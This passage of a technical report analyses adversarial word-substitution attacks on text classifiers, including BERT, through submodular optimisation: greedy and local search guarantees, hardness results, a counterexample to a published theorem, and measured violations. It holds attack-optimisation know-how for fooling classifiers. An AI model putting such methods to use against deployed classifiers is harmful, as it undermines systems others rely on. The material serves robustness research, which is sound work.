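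Hard cases can survive small random changes to a network's weights, so they do not depend on exact coincidences among those weights. Soltanalian shows this by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), to every weight of a network built from a 3SAT problem. With high probability, the answer to the verification question stays the same. An exact verifier whose average running time over the noise was polynomial for every starting network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists consider impossible. However, an adversary still picks the starting network in this argument, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

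## What does submodularity guarantee for greedy search?

A score is submodular if a change never becomes more useful as other changes accumulate. This rules out scores that stay flat until the last change and then jump. If adding changes also never lowers the score, greedy search achieves at least 63% of the largest possible rise when the only limit is the number of changes. The guarantee drops to 50% when a position has several possible substitutes but can take only one.

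### Marginal gains in a coverage example

Let f(S) be the amount by which the changes in S raise the score above that of the original text, so f(∅) = 0. The *marginal gain* of a further change e is

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S).

The function is monotone if no marginal gain is negative. It is submodular if, whenever S lies inside a larger set T and e is in neither,

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T).

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive because of four cues, and each cue the attacker removes raises the negative label's score by 0.15. Three positions have one substitute each.

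| Change | Cues removed | Gain when made alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0.30 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 0.30 |

Change B gains 0.30 on its own but only 0.15 after C, which has already removed cue 3. Such functions, called coverage functions, are always monotone and submodular. A change gains only from cues that are still there, and making more changes beforehand can't leave more of them. A small neural network can compute such a score with one ReLU unit per cue. If x_A and x_C are 1 when the attacker makes those changes and 0 otherwise, cue 1 contributes 0.15 · (1 − ReLU(1 − x_A − x_C)).

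A score can be monotone or submodular without being both. In the max-cut triangle, substituting at vertex 2 changes the score by +2 if it comes first, by 0 after vertex 1, and by −2 after vertices 1 and 3. These gains diminish, so the score is submodular, but it is not monotone because the last gain is negative. The score ReLU(xₐ + x_b + x_c + x_d − 3) is monotone but not submodular, because the fourth change adds 1 after the first three add nothing. In an additive score, each change always adds the same amount, so the submodularity condition holds with equality.

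Lei and colleagues list an equivalent condition on pairs of changes: whatever the attacker has already changed, two further changes together never gain more than the sum of their separate gains. A single violation proves that a score is not submodular, but confirming submodularity by queries alone requires scoring every possible text. With twenty words and one substitute each, that is 2²⁰ texts, about a million, and by then the attacker has already seen the worst case. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when submodularity follows from the structure of the model, as it does for a few restricted kinds of classifier.

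### The proof of the 1 − 1/e bound

Suppose greedy search makes m changes and, for now, that each position has only one substitute, so the edit budget is the only constraint. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the bound for this case in 1978.

Let O be the best set of m changes and Sᵢ the set that greedy search has chosen after i steps. The proof compares the gain from the next greedy step with the gain from adding all of O to Sᵢ.

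1. Because f is monotone, f(Sᵢ ∪ O) is at least f(O). Adding O therefore raises the value by at least the remaining distance, f(O) − f(Sᵢ).
2. Now add the members of O one at a time. Because f is submodular, each gains at most what it would gain if added directly to Sᵢ.
3. The next greedy change gains at least as much as any member of O would, since greedy search picks the largest gain available. The m members of O together therefore gain at most m times as much as that one change.

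Combining the three steps gives

f(O) − f(Sᵢ) ≤ m · [f(Sᵢ₊₁) − f(Sᵢ)].

Each greedy step thus closes at least 1/m of the remaining distance to the optimum and leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/m of it. The distance at the start is f(O), so after m steps

f(S_m) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/m)^m] · f(O).

The guaranteed share is 75% for two changes, 68.4% for four and 65.1% for ten. As the number of changes, m, grows, the share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

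The four-cue example shows that the bound for two changes is exact. The best pair is A and B, which removes all four cues for a rise of 0.60. But each of the three changes gains 0.30 as a first step, and if greedy search breaks the tie by choosing C, its second change adds only 0.15. The total rise is then 0.45, which is 75% of 0.60.

The same argument gives a better factor if greedy search may make more changes than the optimum it is compared with. After ℓ steps, greedy search achieves at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/m)^ℓ of the best rise possible with m changes. Eight greedy changes therefore achieve at least 89.9% of the best rise possible with four.

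The first two steps of the proof also give an upper bound for an individual text. No set of m changes can raise the score by more than f(S) plus the m largest marginal gains still available after S. If greedy search breaks the tie in the example by choosing A, it then adds B and reaches 0.60. C would add nothing further, so no pair can do better. The general factor of 75% shows only that the optimum is at most 0.80. Computing this bound takes one more round of queries, and the bound is valid only if the score is monotone and submodular.

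The guarantee is stronger when the changes overlap less. The *total curvature* c is the largest fraction of its initial gain that any change loses when it comes after all the others. Conforti and Cornuéjols showed in 1984 that greedy search is guaranteed at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the best possible score. This factor is 63% when some change can lose its entire gain (c = 1) and 79% when no change loses more than half. It approaches 100% as c approaches zero, where the score becomes additive.

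### Why no efficient algorithm has a better factor

With a coverage score and one substitute per position, the attack is the *maximum coverage* problem, which is to choose m sets that together cover as many points as possible. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e + ε of the maximum coverage for any fixed ε > 0.

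The proof turns a version of 3SAT into a coverage problem. In this version, either all clauses can be true at once or at least a fixed fraction of them must be false, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. If all clauses can be true, the allowed number of sets can cover every point without overlap. Otherwise, no selection of that size covers much more than a 1 − 1/e fraction of the points. An algorithm that guaranteed a better factor could therefore tell the two cases apart.

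The number 1 − 1/e comes from how Feige builds the sets. Each building block is a collection of points that he splits into m equal parts in several different ways. The m parts of a single split cover all the points. Parts from different splits overlap as independent random choices would, so each new part covers only 1/m of the points still uncovered, and m of them cover a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m, which approaches 1 − 1/e as m grows. The four cues are a small example of this design, where changes A and B are the two halves of one split and C is half of another.

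Feige's limit applies even to an attacker who knows every weight of the model. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, proved a limit on what an algorithm can achieve with a given amount of computation, without assuming anything about NP. They consider algorithms that try every possible set of q changes and complete each one greedily. With N possible changes to choose from, this takes on the order of N^(q+1) computations and guarantees a factor of

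1 − ((m − q)/m) · ((m − q − 1)/(m − q))^(m−q).

For an edit budget of four, the factors are as follows.

| Changes tried exhaustively (q) | Computations grow as | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain greedy) | N | 68.4% |
| 1 | N² | 77.8% |
| 2 | N³ | 87.5% |
| 3 | N⁴ | 100% |

Nemhauser and Wolsey's main result is that no algorithm using the same order of computations can guarantee more. Trying a few changes (q of them) exhaustively improves the guarantee when the budget m is small, but for any fixed q the factor falls towards 1 − 1/e as m grows.

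Both limits concern the hardest functions in the class, and greedy search may do much better on a particular text. An attacker who instead wants the *fewest* changes that remove every cue faces the set cover problem, where the guarantee is much weaker. With p cues, greedy search may need up to about ln p times the minimum number of changes, or about 6.9 times for a thousand cues. Feige showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially lower multiple, unless every problem in NP can be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time.

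### One substitute per position

Most attacks allow several substitutes per position, so the attacker must also obey the partition matroid constraint, which permits at most one substitute at each position. Adding an edit budget of m changes still leaves a matroid. If one allowed set is smaller than another, it has fewer than m changes, so the budget permits one more.

In a second 1978 paper, Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that greedy search achieves at least half the optimal value for monotone submodular functions under any matroid constraint. Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007) set out to improve on this factor of 1/2 in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*. Greedy search can do this badly with only two positions.

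| Substitute | Position | Cues removed | Gain when made alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | X (worth 0.30) and Z (worth 0.01) | 0.31 |
| b | 1 | Y (worth 0.30) | 0.30 |
| c | 2 | X (worth 0.30) | 0.30 |

Greedy search takes a, which is slightly better than the others. This fills position 1, so b is no longer available, and c adds nothing because cue X is already gone. The final rise is 0.31, which is 52% of the 0.60 that b and c give together. This ratio approaches 50% as the value of cue Z shrinks towards zero.

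It cannot fall below 50%. Suppose first that the attacker may change every position, and compare the greedy and optimal substitutes at each one. When greedy search filled the position, the optimal substitute was also available, so the greedy choice gained at least as much as the optimal one would have gained at that moment. By submodularity, it also gained at least as much as the optimal one would gain on top of the finished greedy selection S. Adding the whole optimal selection O to S therefore raises the value by at most f(S), which gives

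f(O) ≤ f(S ∪ O) ≤ 2 · f(S).

With an edit budget, the optimal solution may change positions that greedy search did not. The substitutes at those positions were available at every greedy step, so we can compare each one with any greedy change that has not yet been paired, and the proof still holds.

The combined set S ∪ O may contain two substitutes for the same position, although a text can hold only one. The proof therefore assumes that f can be extended to such sets and stay monotone and submodular. A coverage score can be extended by counting the cues that either word removes. Liu and colleagues give all such sets a score of zero, which would not work here because adding a second word would lower the score, so f would not be monotone.

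Liu and colleagues also write that plain greedy search reaches 1 − 1/e of the optimum for monotone submodular scores under the partition matroid constraint. They cite the theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, but that theorem covers a limit on the total number of chosen elements, not a limit of one per position. The two-position example contradicts their claim, because its score is monotone and submodular and greedy search reaches only 52%. With only a limit of two elements in total, greedy search would take a and then b for a rise of 0.61, but the partition constraint forbids this because both words are substitutes for position 1. The correct factor for plain greedy search is 1/2, except when each position has only one substitute, so that the constraint excludes nothing.

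Lei and colleagues claim the 1 − 1/e guarantee for their function of *positions*, which already includes the choice of substitutes. The edit budget is then the only constraint, so the theorem applies. In the example, the function's value is 0.31 for position 1, 0.30 for position 2, and 0.60 for both together. Greedy search over positions finds the optimum because it can change the substitute at position 1 after adding position 2.

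Greedy search needs many more queries if it reconsiders earlier substitutes. For a twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word and a budget of four changes, ordinary greedy search, which leaves earlier substitutes in place, needs 741 queries. Greedy search over positions needs 250,341 if it tries every combination of substitutes at the chosen positions and never repeats a query. Each further change multiplies the number of queries per candidate position by eleven. Lei and colleagues state that greedy search achieves the factor in polynomial time, but this holds only if the edit budget is fixed or the model's structure makes the best combination easy to find. Ordinary greedy search has a general guarantee of only 1/2.

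### Continuous greedy

A more elaborate algorithm restores the factor of 1 − 1/e under the matroid constraint. Chekuri and colleagues first proved this for a class of functions that includes coverage functions, and *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Calinescu, Chekuri and colleagues, 2011) extended the result to all monotone submodular functions. The algorithm, *continuous greedy*, chooses fractions of substitutes to avoid committing to one too early.

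Every substitute gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights at one position may add up to at most 1. F is the average value of f over random sets that include each substitute independently, with probability equal to its weight. All weights start at zero. At each small step, the algorithm estimates how much adding each substitute to the random set would raise f on average, finds the allowed set with the largest total gain, and slightly increases the weights of its members. Without an edit budget, this set consists of the best substitute at each position.

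In the two-position example, the algorithm begins by increasing the weights of a and c. As c gains weight, it is more likely to have already removed cue X, so the average gain of a falls. Once the weight of c passes 1/30, b is the better choice for position 1, and the algorithm increases b's weight instead of a's from then on. With very small steps, it ends with a weight of 1 for c, 0.97 for b and 0.03 for a. Drawing one substitute per position with these probabilities gives an average rise of 0.59, compared with 0.31 for plain greedy search and 0.60 for the optimum.

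The proof follows the same idea as the one for m separate steps. As the process runs from time 0 to time 1, F grows at a rate of at least f(O) − F, the remaining distance to the optimum, so at most 1/e of the initial distance is left at the end. The algorithm must then round the fractions to an actual selection. Drawing one substitute per position loses nothing on average, but an additional edit budget requires a more careful rounding method. *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) achieves the same 1 − 1/e guarantee without rounding. It uses greedy search followed by local search, which improves a selection through small changes, and both phases maximise a related function instead of f.

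Continuous greedy is hard to use against a real model. Estimating the averages takes many evaluations, and some of the random sets contain two substitutes for the same position. An attacker who can only query the model cannot get a value for such a set, and so cannot run the algorithm in this form.

### A high score is not a changed label

The approximation factor applies to the rise in score, whereas an attack succeeds only if the label changes. Suppose the wrong label has a score of 0.10 on the original text and 0.70 in the worst case. Greedy search with a factor of 1 − 1/e is then assured of 63% of the 0.60 rise, which brings the score to about 0.48, just short of the 0.5 needed with two labels. (The earlier figure of 0.44 for the same worst case did not use the starting score.)

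The exact bound is slightly better for small edit budgets, guaranteeing a score of 0.503 with five changes and 0.499 with six. If positions have several substitutes, the factor of 1/2 guarantees only 0.40.

In the limit of large budgets, greedy search is guaranteed to change the label only if the worst-case score is well above the threshold.

| Score on the original text | Worst case needed with factor 1 − 1/e | Worst case needed with factor 1/2 |
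|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

In their experiments, Lei and colleagues set a higher target, continuing the attack until the wrong label's score reaches 0.7 or the limit on changes runs out. For large budgets and a starting score of 0.10, the factor of 1 − 1/e cannot guarantee that target, because greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.67 even if the worst-case substitutions would raise the score to 1.00.

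A slightly larger edit budget can close the gap. If the best ten changes raise the score from 0.10 to 0.70, ten greedy changes are guaranteed to reach only 0.49, but eleven are guaranteed to reach 0.51. This again assumes one substitute per position.

The guarantee also depends on the scale of the score. Lei and colleagues prove their submodularity results for classifier outputs before the softmax, the final step that turns outputs into probabilities and can change whether gains diminish. Suppose a two-label model's log-odds for the wrong label, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the true label's, rise from −4 on the original text to +1 in the worst case. If the log-odds are submodular, greedy search is guaranteed at least 63% of that increase, which brings them to −0.84, a probability of 0.30. Applying the same percentage to the increase in probability would give 0.47, but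 this is guaranteed only if the probabilities are submodular too.

A defender can also use the factor to bound the worst case from the result of a failed attack. Suppose greedy search raises the wrong label's score from 0.10 to 0.34 before its budget runs out. With a factor of 1 − 1/e, the worst case is at most 0.10 + 0.24/0.632, or 0.48, so the classifier is robust on this text. With a factor of 1/2, the upper limit is 0.58, so a successful attack may still exist.

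## Which text classifiers are submodular under attack?

Lei and colleagues claim that the score is submodular for two kinds of text classifier, a simplified convolutional network and a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. Both theorems are about f(S), the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only positions in S. This function is always monotone, so only diminishing returns need to be proved.

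The proof for the convolutional network contains an error, and the theorem is false when a word may have more than one substitute. The theorem for the recurrent network is correct, but the networks it covers are so simple that an attacker can find the exact worst case without greedy search.

### The theorem for convolutional networks

A convolutional text classifier applies a set of filters to every window of h neighbouring words. Each filter multiplies the word vectors in the window by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function φ, such as ReLU. Max pooling keeps only each filter's largest output over the whole text, and a final layer adds up these largest outputs with weights a₁, a₂, and so on. For windows of one word, the result is

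score = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ · maxᵢ φ(wⱼ · vᵢ + bⱼ),

where vᵢ is the vector of word i, and wⱼ and bⱼ are the weights and bias of filter j.

Theorem 1 of Lei and colleagues states that f is submodular under these conditions:

1. The windows do not overlap.
2. None of the final weights a₁, a₂, … is negative.
3. Every substitute gives every filter at least as large an input as the original word does.
4. The activation φ never decreases, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.
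5. The network has no softmax and no dropout (the random switching-off of units), so the score is the raw output for the target label.

The proof is easiest to see with one filter and fixed substitutes. Suppose the filter's largest output is 0.5 and a change would produce an output of 0.8, a gain of 0.3. If other changes have already raised the largest output to 0.7, the same change gains only 0.1, and at 0.9 it gains nothing. By condition 3, further changes never lower the largest output, so the gain never grows. Adding up the filters preserves this property as long as no final weight is negative.

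### A counterexample with two substitutes for one word

This argument works while the substitutes stay fixed, but in f(S) the attacker chooses the best substitutes separately for each set S. The following counterexample, which is original to this report, relies on that choice. The network has one-word windows and three filters, each with a final weight of 1. A filter outputs 1 if some word in the text has the feature it detects, and 0 otherwise. The original words have none of the three features.

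| Word | Substitute | Features it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 1 and 2 |
| 1 | q | 3 |
| 2 | r | 1 |
| 3 | s | 2 |

In this network, each word has a vector with three entries, one per feature, and each filter passes one entry through a ReLU unit. All five conditions of the theorem hold. The values of f are as follows.

| Positions the attacker may change | A best choice | f |
|---|---|---|
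| 1 | p | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | p | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | p | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | q, r and s | 3 |

Adding word 3 to the set of words the attacker can change adds nothing to f when the set contains only word 1, but adds 1 when it contains words 1 and 2. The gain is larger for the larger set, so f is not submodular. This happens because p alone supplies features 1 and 2, which r and s can also supply together. Replacing p with q therefore increases f only when both r and s are available.

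The faulty step is in appendix A.4 of the paper. Lei and colleagues correctly show that, for fixed substitutes, changing one more word gains no more after additional changes than before them. They then equate the increase in f with the largest gain from that change under any choice of the other substitutes. But an increase in f is the difference between two maxima, and the attacker may reach each maximum with different substitutes. In the example, changing word 3 gains 1 if word 1 is q, so the largest gain is 1. The increase in f is 0, because an attacker limited to word 1 would have chosen p. Once word 2 is also available, the largest gain and the increase in f are both 1. The proof therefore establishes that 1 ≥ 1, while submodularity would require 0 ≥ 1.

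The April 2019 version of the paper does not correct this step. An anonymous submission of the same work, *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, has the same theorem with the same conditions. Its abstract claims submodularity for "some popular neural network text classifiers" but omits the 2019 abstract's qualification, "under simplifying assumption".

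The error also undermines the guarantee for greedy search over positions. Consider a larger example with an edit budget of four.

| Word | Substitute | Features it switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 1, 2 and 3 (worth 1 each) |
| 1 | q | 4 (worth 2) |
| 2, 3 and 4 | one each | 1, 2 and 3 respectively |
| 5, 6 and 7 | one each | a separate minor feature each (worth 0.01) |

Greedy search first picks word 1, where the substitute p scores 3. Adding word 2 does not raise the score, because p still gives 3 and q with the substitute for word 2 also gives 3. The same is true of words 3 and 4, so greedy search uses its other three changes on words 5, 6 and 7 and ends with 3.03. The best four changes are q and the substitutes for words 2, 3 and 4, which score 5. Greedy search therefore reaches 61% of the optimum, less than the 68.4% that submodularity would guarantee for four changes. In larger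 versions of the example, the share falls towards 50%.

A weaker guarantee holds for one-word windows if the attacker chooses substitutes instead of positions. The score can be extended to allow several substitutes at one position, with each filter keeping the largest output among them. The argument for fixed substitutes shows that this extended score is monotone and submodular. Ordinary greedy search therefore has an approximation factor of 1/2, and continuous greedy has a factor of 1 − 1/e. An attacker who knows the filters can compute the extended score and therefore run continuous greedy.

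### What remains with one substitute per word

Theorem 1 holds when every word has only one substitute and every window contains one word. Each change then raises the filters' outputs or leaves them unchanged, and no final weight is negative, so the attacker does best by changing every position in S. The attacker has no choice of substitutes to revise, so the argument for fixed substitutes becomes a complete proof. The theorem also holds when a word has several substitutes, provided one of them is at least as good as the others for every filter.

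Lei and colleagues extend their proof to longer windows by treating each window as a single word. This fails even with one substitute per word, because two changes may fall in the same window. For two words in one window, let xᵢ be 1 if the attacker changes word i and 0 otherwise, and let a filter compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its output is 0 after either change alone and 1 after both, so the second change adds more than the first. The theorem still fails without the ReLU. If the filter outputs x₁ + x₂ on this window and 1 on another, its largest output stays at 1 after either change alone and rises to 2 after both.

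The theorem also needs its other conditions. In each of these examples, the network has one-word windows and two words have one substitute each.

| Condition dropped | Example | No change | Word 1 | Word 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No negative final weights | Each substitute switches on its own feature (weight 1) and a shared feature (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Substitutes never lower a filter | Substitute 1 adds feature A but removes feature B; substitute 2 also has feature B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
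| No softmax | Each substitute raises the log-odds by 2, starting from −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 |

The four columns on the right give the value of f when the attacker may change the named words. In the example with negative weights, the two substitutes share a penalty that applies only once when the attacker uses both. In the softmax example, the log-odds are additive, but changing word 2 raises the probability by 0.10 on its own and by 0.38 after word 1 has been changed.

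Even without the softmax, a high raw output for the target label does not guarantee that the model predicts that label. The model predicts the label with the largest output, and the same changes may raise another label's output even more. The theorem applies to the log-odds of a two-label classifier only if condition 2 holds for the difference between the two labels' final weights.

Trained networks are unlikely to satisfy these conditions. Some filters usually detect evidence for the correct label, so their weights in the log-odds of the wrong label are negative. Condition 3 is even harder to satisfy. If a network has 100 filters and a synonym is equally likely to raise or lower each filter's input, independently of the others, only about one synonym in 10³⁰ would lower none of them. A network with one-word windows also ignores word order, because max pooling discards the position of each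 output.

In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier with three-word windows, allowing up to 15 substitutes per word and leaving dropout on during the attack. The corrected theorem therefore does not cover this classifier.

### Why 1 − 1/e is the best factor for this network

The corrected theorem gives greedy search a factor of 1 − 1/e, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor for these networks unless P = NP. The hardness result follows by reduction from maximum coverage. Any instance of that problem can be encoded as a network with one filter per point and a text with one word per set. Each word's only substitute switches on the filters for the points in its set, and every final weight is 1.

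The score then counts the covered points, and choosing m words to change is the same as choosing m sets. An algorithm that guaranteed more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible score for every such network would give the same guarantee for maximum coverage, which Feige's theorem rules out.

The network needs more filters as the number of points grows. With a fixed number J of filters, at most J words can supply the largest outputs, so the attacker never needs more than J changes. If the edit budget is at least J, the attacker can easily find the worst case by taking, for each filter, the word whose substitute gives the largest output and changing it if this raises the filter's current maximum. With a smaller budget, exhaustive search over sets of positions takes polynomial time for fixed J, but the exponent can be as large as J.

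### The cost of computing f(S)

With one substitute per word, the corrected theorem also allows f(S) to be computed with a single query, using the text with every position in S changed. With k substitutes per position, computing f(S) may take up to (k+1)^|S| queries. The gradient-guided attack of Lei and colleagues tries every combination for five words at a time, so with 15 substitutes per word, each round may involve up to 16⁵ = 1,048,576 texts.

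Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the best attack on every network, even if the attacker knows the weights and all five conditions of Theorem 1 hold. This is because a 3SAT problem can be encoded as an attack on such a network. Each word position stands for a variable and has two substitutes, "true" and "false", and each filter stands for a clause. The filter for "A or not B or C" switches on if the attacker chooses "true" for A, "false" for B or "true" for C. The original words don't switch on any filter.

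When S contains every position, f(S) is the largest number of clauses that can be true at once. It equals the total number of clauses exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution, so computing this single value is NP-hard.

### The theorem for recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a summary of what it has read, called the hidden state. In Theorem 2 of Lei and colleagues, the hidden state is a single number hₜ, and the network computes

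hₜ = φ(w · hₜ₋₁ + uₜ), score = y · hₙ,

where uₜ is the contribution of word t, a weighted sum of the entries of its vector plus a constant. The theorem states that f is submodular if w and y are positive and φ is non-decreasing and concave, meaning that its slope never increases. Several substitutes per word are allowed.

The published proof again treats a difference of maxima as a maximum of differences, but here the error does not affect the conclusion. A word influences the score only through uₜ, and increasing uₜ never lowers the score. The best option at each position is therefore the one with the largest uₜ, whatever the other words are, so the attacker has no reason to revise earlier choices.

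The last step is to show that changes have diminishing returns. Suppose changing an early word raises the hidden state. If the attacker has also changed a later word, that word's larger contribution moves the input of φ to a flatter part of the curve, so the earlier increase has less effect. All later steps preserve this relation because they are also non-decreasing and concave. Likewise, the early change reduces the effect of the later one by moving it to a flatter part of the curve.

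The activation φ(z) = 1 − e^(−z) satisfies the conditions. Let a text have two words, with w = y = 1 and an initial hidden state of 0, and let each substitute raise its word's contribution from 0 to 1. Changing word 1 gains 0.47 on its own but only 0.17 if word 2 has already been changed, while the gain from changing word 2 falls from 0.63 to 0.34 if word 1 has already been changed.

None of the common activations is both non-decreasing and concave on the whole line. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the slopes of tanh and the sigmoid increase for negative inputs. A bounded activation can meet both conditions only if it is constant, because any other non-decreasing concave function tends to negative infinity as its input does.

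With ReLU, diminishing returns can fail in a text of two words. Suppose substitute 1 raises u₁ from 0 to 1 and substitute 2 raises u₂ from −1 to 0, again with w = y = 1. The score is 0 after either change alone and 1 after both. Diminishing returns can also fail with tanh. Raising u₂ from −3 to −2 adds 0.03 to the score when u₁ is 0, but 0.13 when u₁ is 1. The theorem still applies to networks whose inputs stay in the range where the activation is concave, which for tanh and the sigmoid means inputs that are never negative. On nonnegative inputs ReLU is linear, so the score is additive.

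The positive weight w is also restrictive, because a substitute that raises the score in one context can never lower it in another. Such a network can't represent negation, where "good" should count as positive on its own but as negative after "not". The recurrent classifier in Lei and colleagues' experiments was an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, with 512 hidden units.

For the networks of Theorem 2, dynamic programming finds the exact worst case, so the attacker does not need greedy search. For each position and number of changes so far, the attacker keeps only the prefix with the highest hidden state. A prefix with a lower hidden state can never lead to a higher final score, because every later step is non-decreasing in the hidden state. For a twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word and a budget of four, this takes about 1,100 updates of the hidden state. The method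 does not use concavity, so it also works with ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

If φ is strictly increasing, the attacker can find the exact worst case, rather than an approximation, using queries alone. Querying the original text and the 200 single substitutions shows which substitute is best at each position. To compare two beginnings, the attacker queries each with the rest of the text unchanged, which takes at most 60 more queries. The total is at most 261 queries, compared with 741 for ordinary greedy search.

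### Measured violations in trained models

A trained model's score may be submodular, or nearly so, even if the model doesn't meet the conditions of either theorem. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring scores directly. They used their function of substitutes, which scores one text per query and, unlike the function of positions, need not be monotone.

One example uses BERT trained on IMDB film reviews. The score is the probability of the label "negative", and the substitutes are "cinema" and "get".

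| Substitutes in the text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 2.432 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "get" | 2.724 × 10⁻⁵ |
| "cinema" | 2.664 × 10⁻⁵ |
| both | 3.141 × 10⁻⁵ |

Substituting "get" gains 2.92 × 10⁻⁶ on its own and 4.77 × 10⁻⁶ after "cinema", so the score is not submodular.

The softmax explains only a small part of this increase. If the two substitutions had independent effects on the log-odds, "get" would gain 3.20 × 10⁻⁶ after "cinema". The log-odds rise by 0.113 when "get" comes first and by 0.165 when it follows "cinema", so the violation persists on the log-odds scale. The violation also doesn't depend on which of the two set functions is used. If these were the only substitutes at their positions, Lei and colleagues' function would take the same four values, because each change raises the score.

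The example does not show that greedy search would perform badly. Greedy search would find the best combination of these two words, and the model assigns a probability above 99.99% to the review being positive in all four texts.

Liu and colleagues also checked 100 texts from each of three datasets: AG's News items with a convolutional classifier, SST-2 film-review sentences with a recurrent one, and IMDB reviews with BERT. Only one of the 300 texts, from SST-2, had a submodular score. They conclude that the score in a word-substitution attack is almost certainly not submodular.

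This is strong evidence about exact submodularity, but the test is very strict. A tiny violation by any one of the 19,000 pairs of substitutions in the twenty-word sentence would be enough to fail it, and pairs can also violate the condition in texts that are already altered. The choice of score also makes failure more likely. The objectives that Liu and colleagues describe are probabilities, and when the model is confident in the correct label, even substitutions whose effects on the log-odds simply add up produce growing gains in the probability of a wrong label.

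In their theoretical analysis, Liu and colleagues give forbidden sets a score of zero, which can cause further violations of submodularity. In the earlier example "I love this movie", adding "film" to the forbidden set {like, favor} leaves the score at zero. Submodularity then requires that adding "film" to {like} not lower the score. If it lowers the score slightly, the function is not submodular, even if the score of every allowed text is additive.

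Some attacks use a score that breaks submodularity whatever the classifier. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) presents one such attack, HydraText. When the attacker can see probabilities, HydraText's score is one minus the probability of the original label until the predicted label changes, and exactly 1 from then on. With two labels, this score violates submodularity whenever two changes flip the label together but neither does alone. Each change alone gains less than 0.5, but whichever is made second raises the score from below 0.5 to 1.

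## What can be guaranteed without submodularity?

Trained classifiers almost never have exactly diminishing returns, so a guarantee for a real attack has to hold even when this property is violated. One approach subtracts a penalty from the guarantee that grows with the largest violation, and another lowers the approximation factor according to the violation's relative size. Liu and colleagues take the first approach and prove a bound for *local search*, which can undo its earlier choices.

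### Local search step by step

Local search starts from the original text. At each step, it scores every text reachable by one insertion (changing a word that is still original), deletion (restoring an original word) or exchange (swapping one chosen substitute for another). It moves to the best of these if it scores higher than the current text. Otherwise it stops, and the current text is a *local optimum*. Local search with only insertions is ordinary greedy search.

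The earlier two-position example shows the benefit of exchanges. At position 1, substitute *a* removes cues X (worth 0.30) and Z (0.01), and *b* removes cue Y (0.30). At position 2, *c* removes X. Suppose *c* also removes an extra cue worth 0.005. Local search first inserts *a*, scoring 0.31, and then *c*, which raises the score to 0.315. It then exchanges *a* for *b* and reaches the optimum, 0.605, whereas greedy search would stay at 0.315.

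Without the extra cue, inserting c after a gains nothing, and no other single move helps. The search stops at 0.31, although b and c together would give 0.60. Liu and colleagues add a final check to the algorithm. If the unchosen substitutes also form an allowed text, the algorithm returns whichever set scores higher, the chosen or the unchosen. Here the unchosen substitutes are b and c, so it returns them, with a score of 0.60. But if position 1 had a third substitute, the unchosen set would contain two words for that position, and the algorithm would return the chosen set, which scores 0.31.

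Liu and colleagues bound the number of queries by O(|V|/ε). Each step takes at most about |V| queries, and if the search accepts only improvements larger than ε, a score between 0 and 1 can rise at most 1/ε times. For example, a twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has 200 texts that differ from the current one in a single word, so with ε = 0.01 the search needs at most about 20,000 queries.

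The count of |V| queries per step is right only if an exchange stays at one position. The formal definition also allows the search to restore one word and change another in the same move. After four changes, this gives 840 possible moves instead of 200. Exchanges within a position are enough for the proof when there is no edit budget. With a budget, the search may need to restore the word at one position before it can change the word at another.

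### From a local optimum to a factor of 1/3 or 1/2

Suppose for now that f is submodular and non-negative on all subsets of V, including those with several substitutes for one word. Let O be the optimal selection and S a local optimum. The proof has three steps.

1. Take a substitute in O that is not in S. Exchanging it for the word that S has at that position does not raise the score, so its gain is at most what that word contributes to S. If S leaves the position unchanged, the gain is at most zero. Adding up these gains, and using diminishing returns, gives 2f(S) ≥ f(S ∪ O) + f(S ∩ O).
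2. Submodularity also means that f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for any two sets. Applied to S ∪ O and V \ S, this gives f(S ∪ O) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(V) + f(O \ S).
3. Applied to S ∩ O and O \ S, it gives f(S ∩ O) + f(O \ S) ≥ f(O) + f(∅).

Adding the three inequalities and dropping f(V) and f(∅), which are not negative, leaves

2f(S) + f(V \ S) ≥ f(O).

At least one of S and V \ S therefore achieves a third of the optimum. If f(V \ S) is zero, S achieves half.

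If the search ignores improvements of up to ε, we must add nε to the left side. For twenty words and ε = 0.01, this adds 0.20, a large loss on a score that cannot exceed 1. Reducing ε to 0.001 lowers the loss to 0.02 but raises the query limit to about 200,000.

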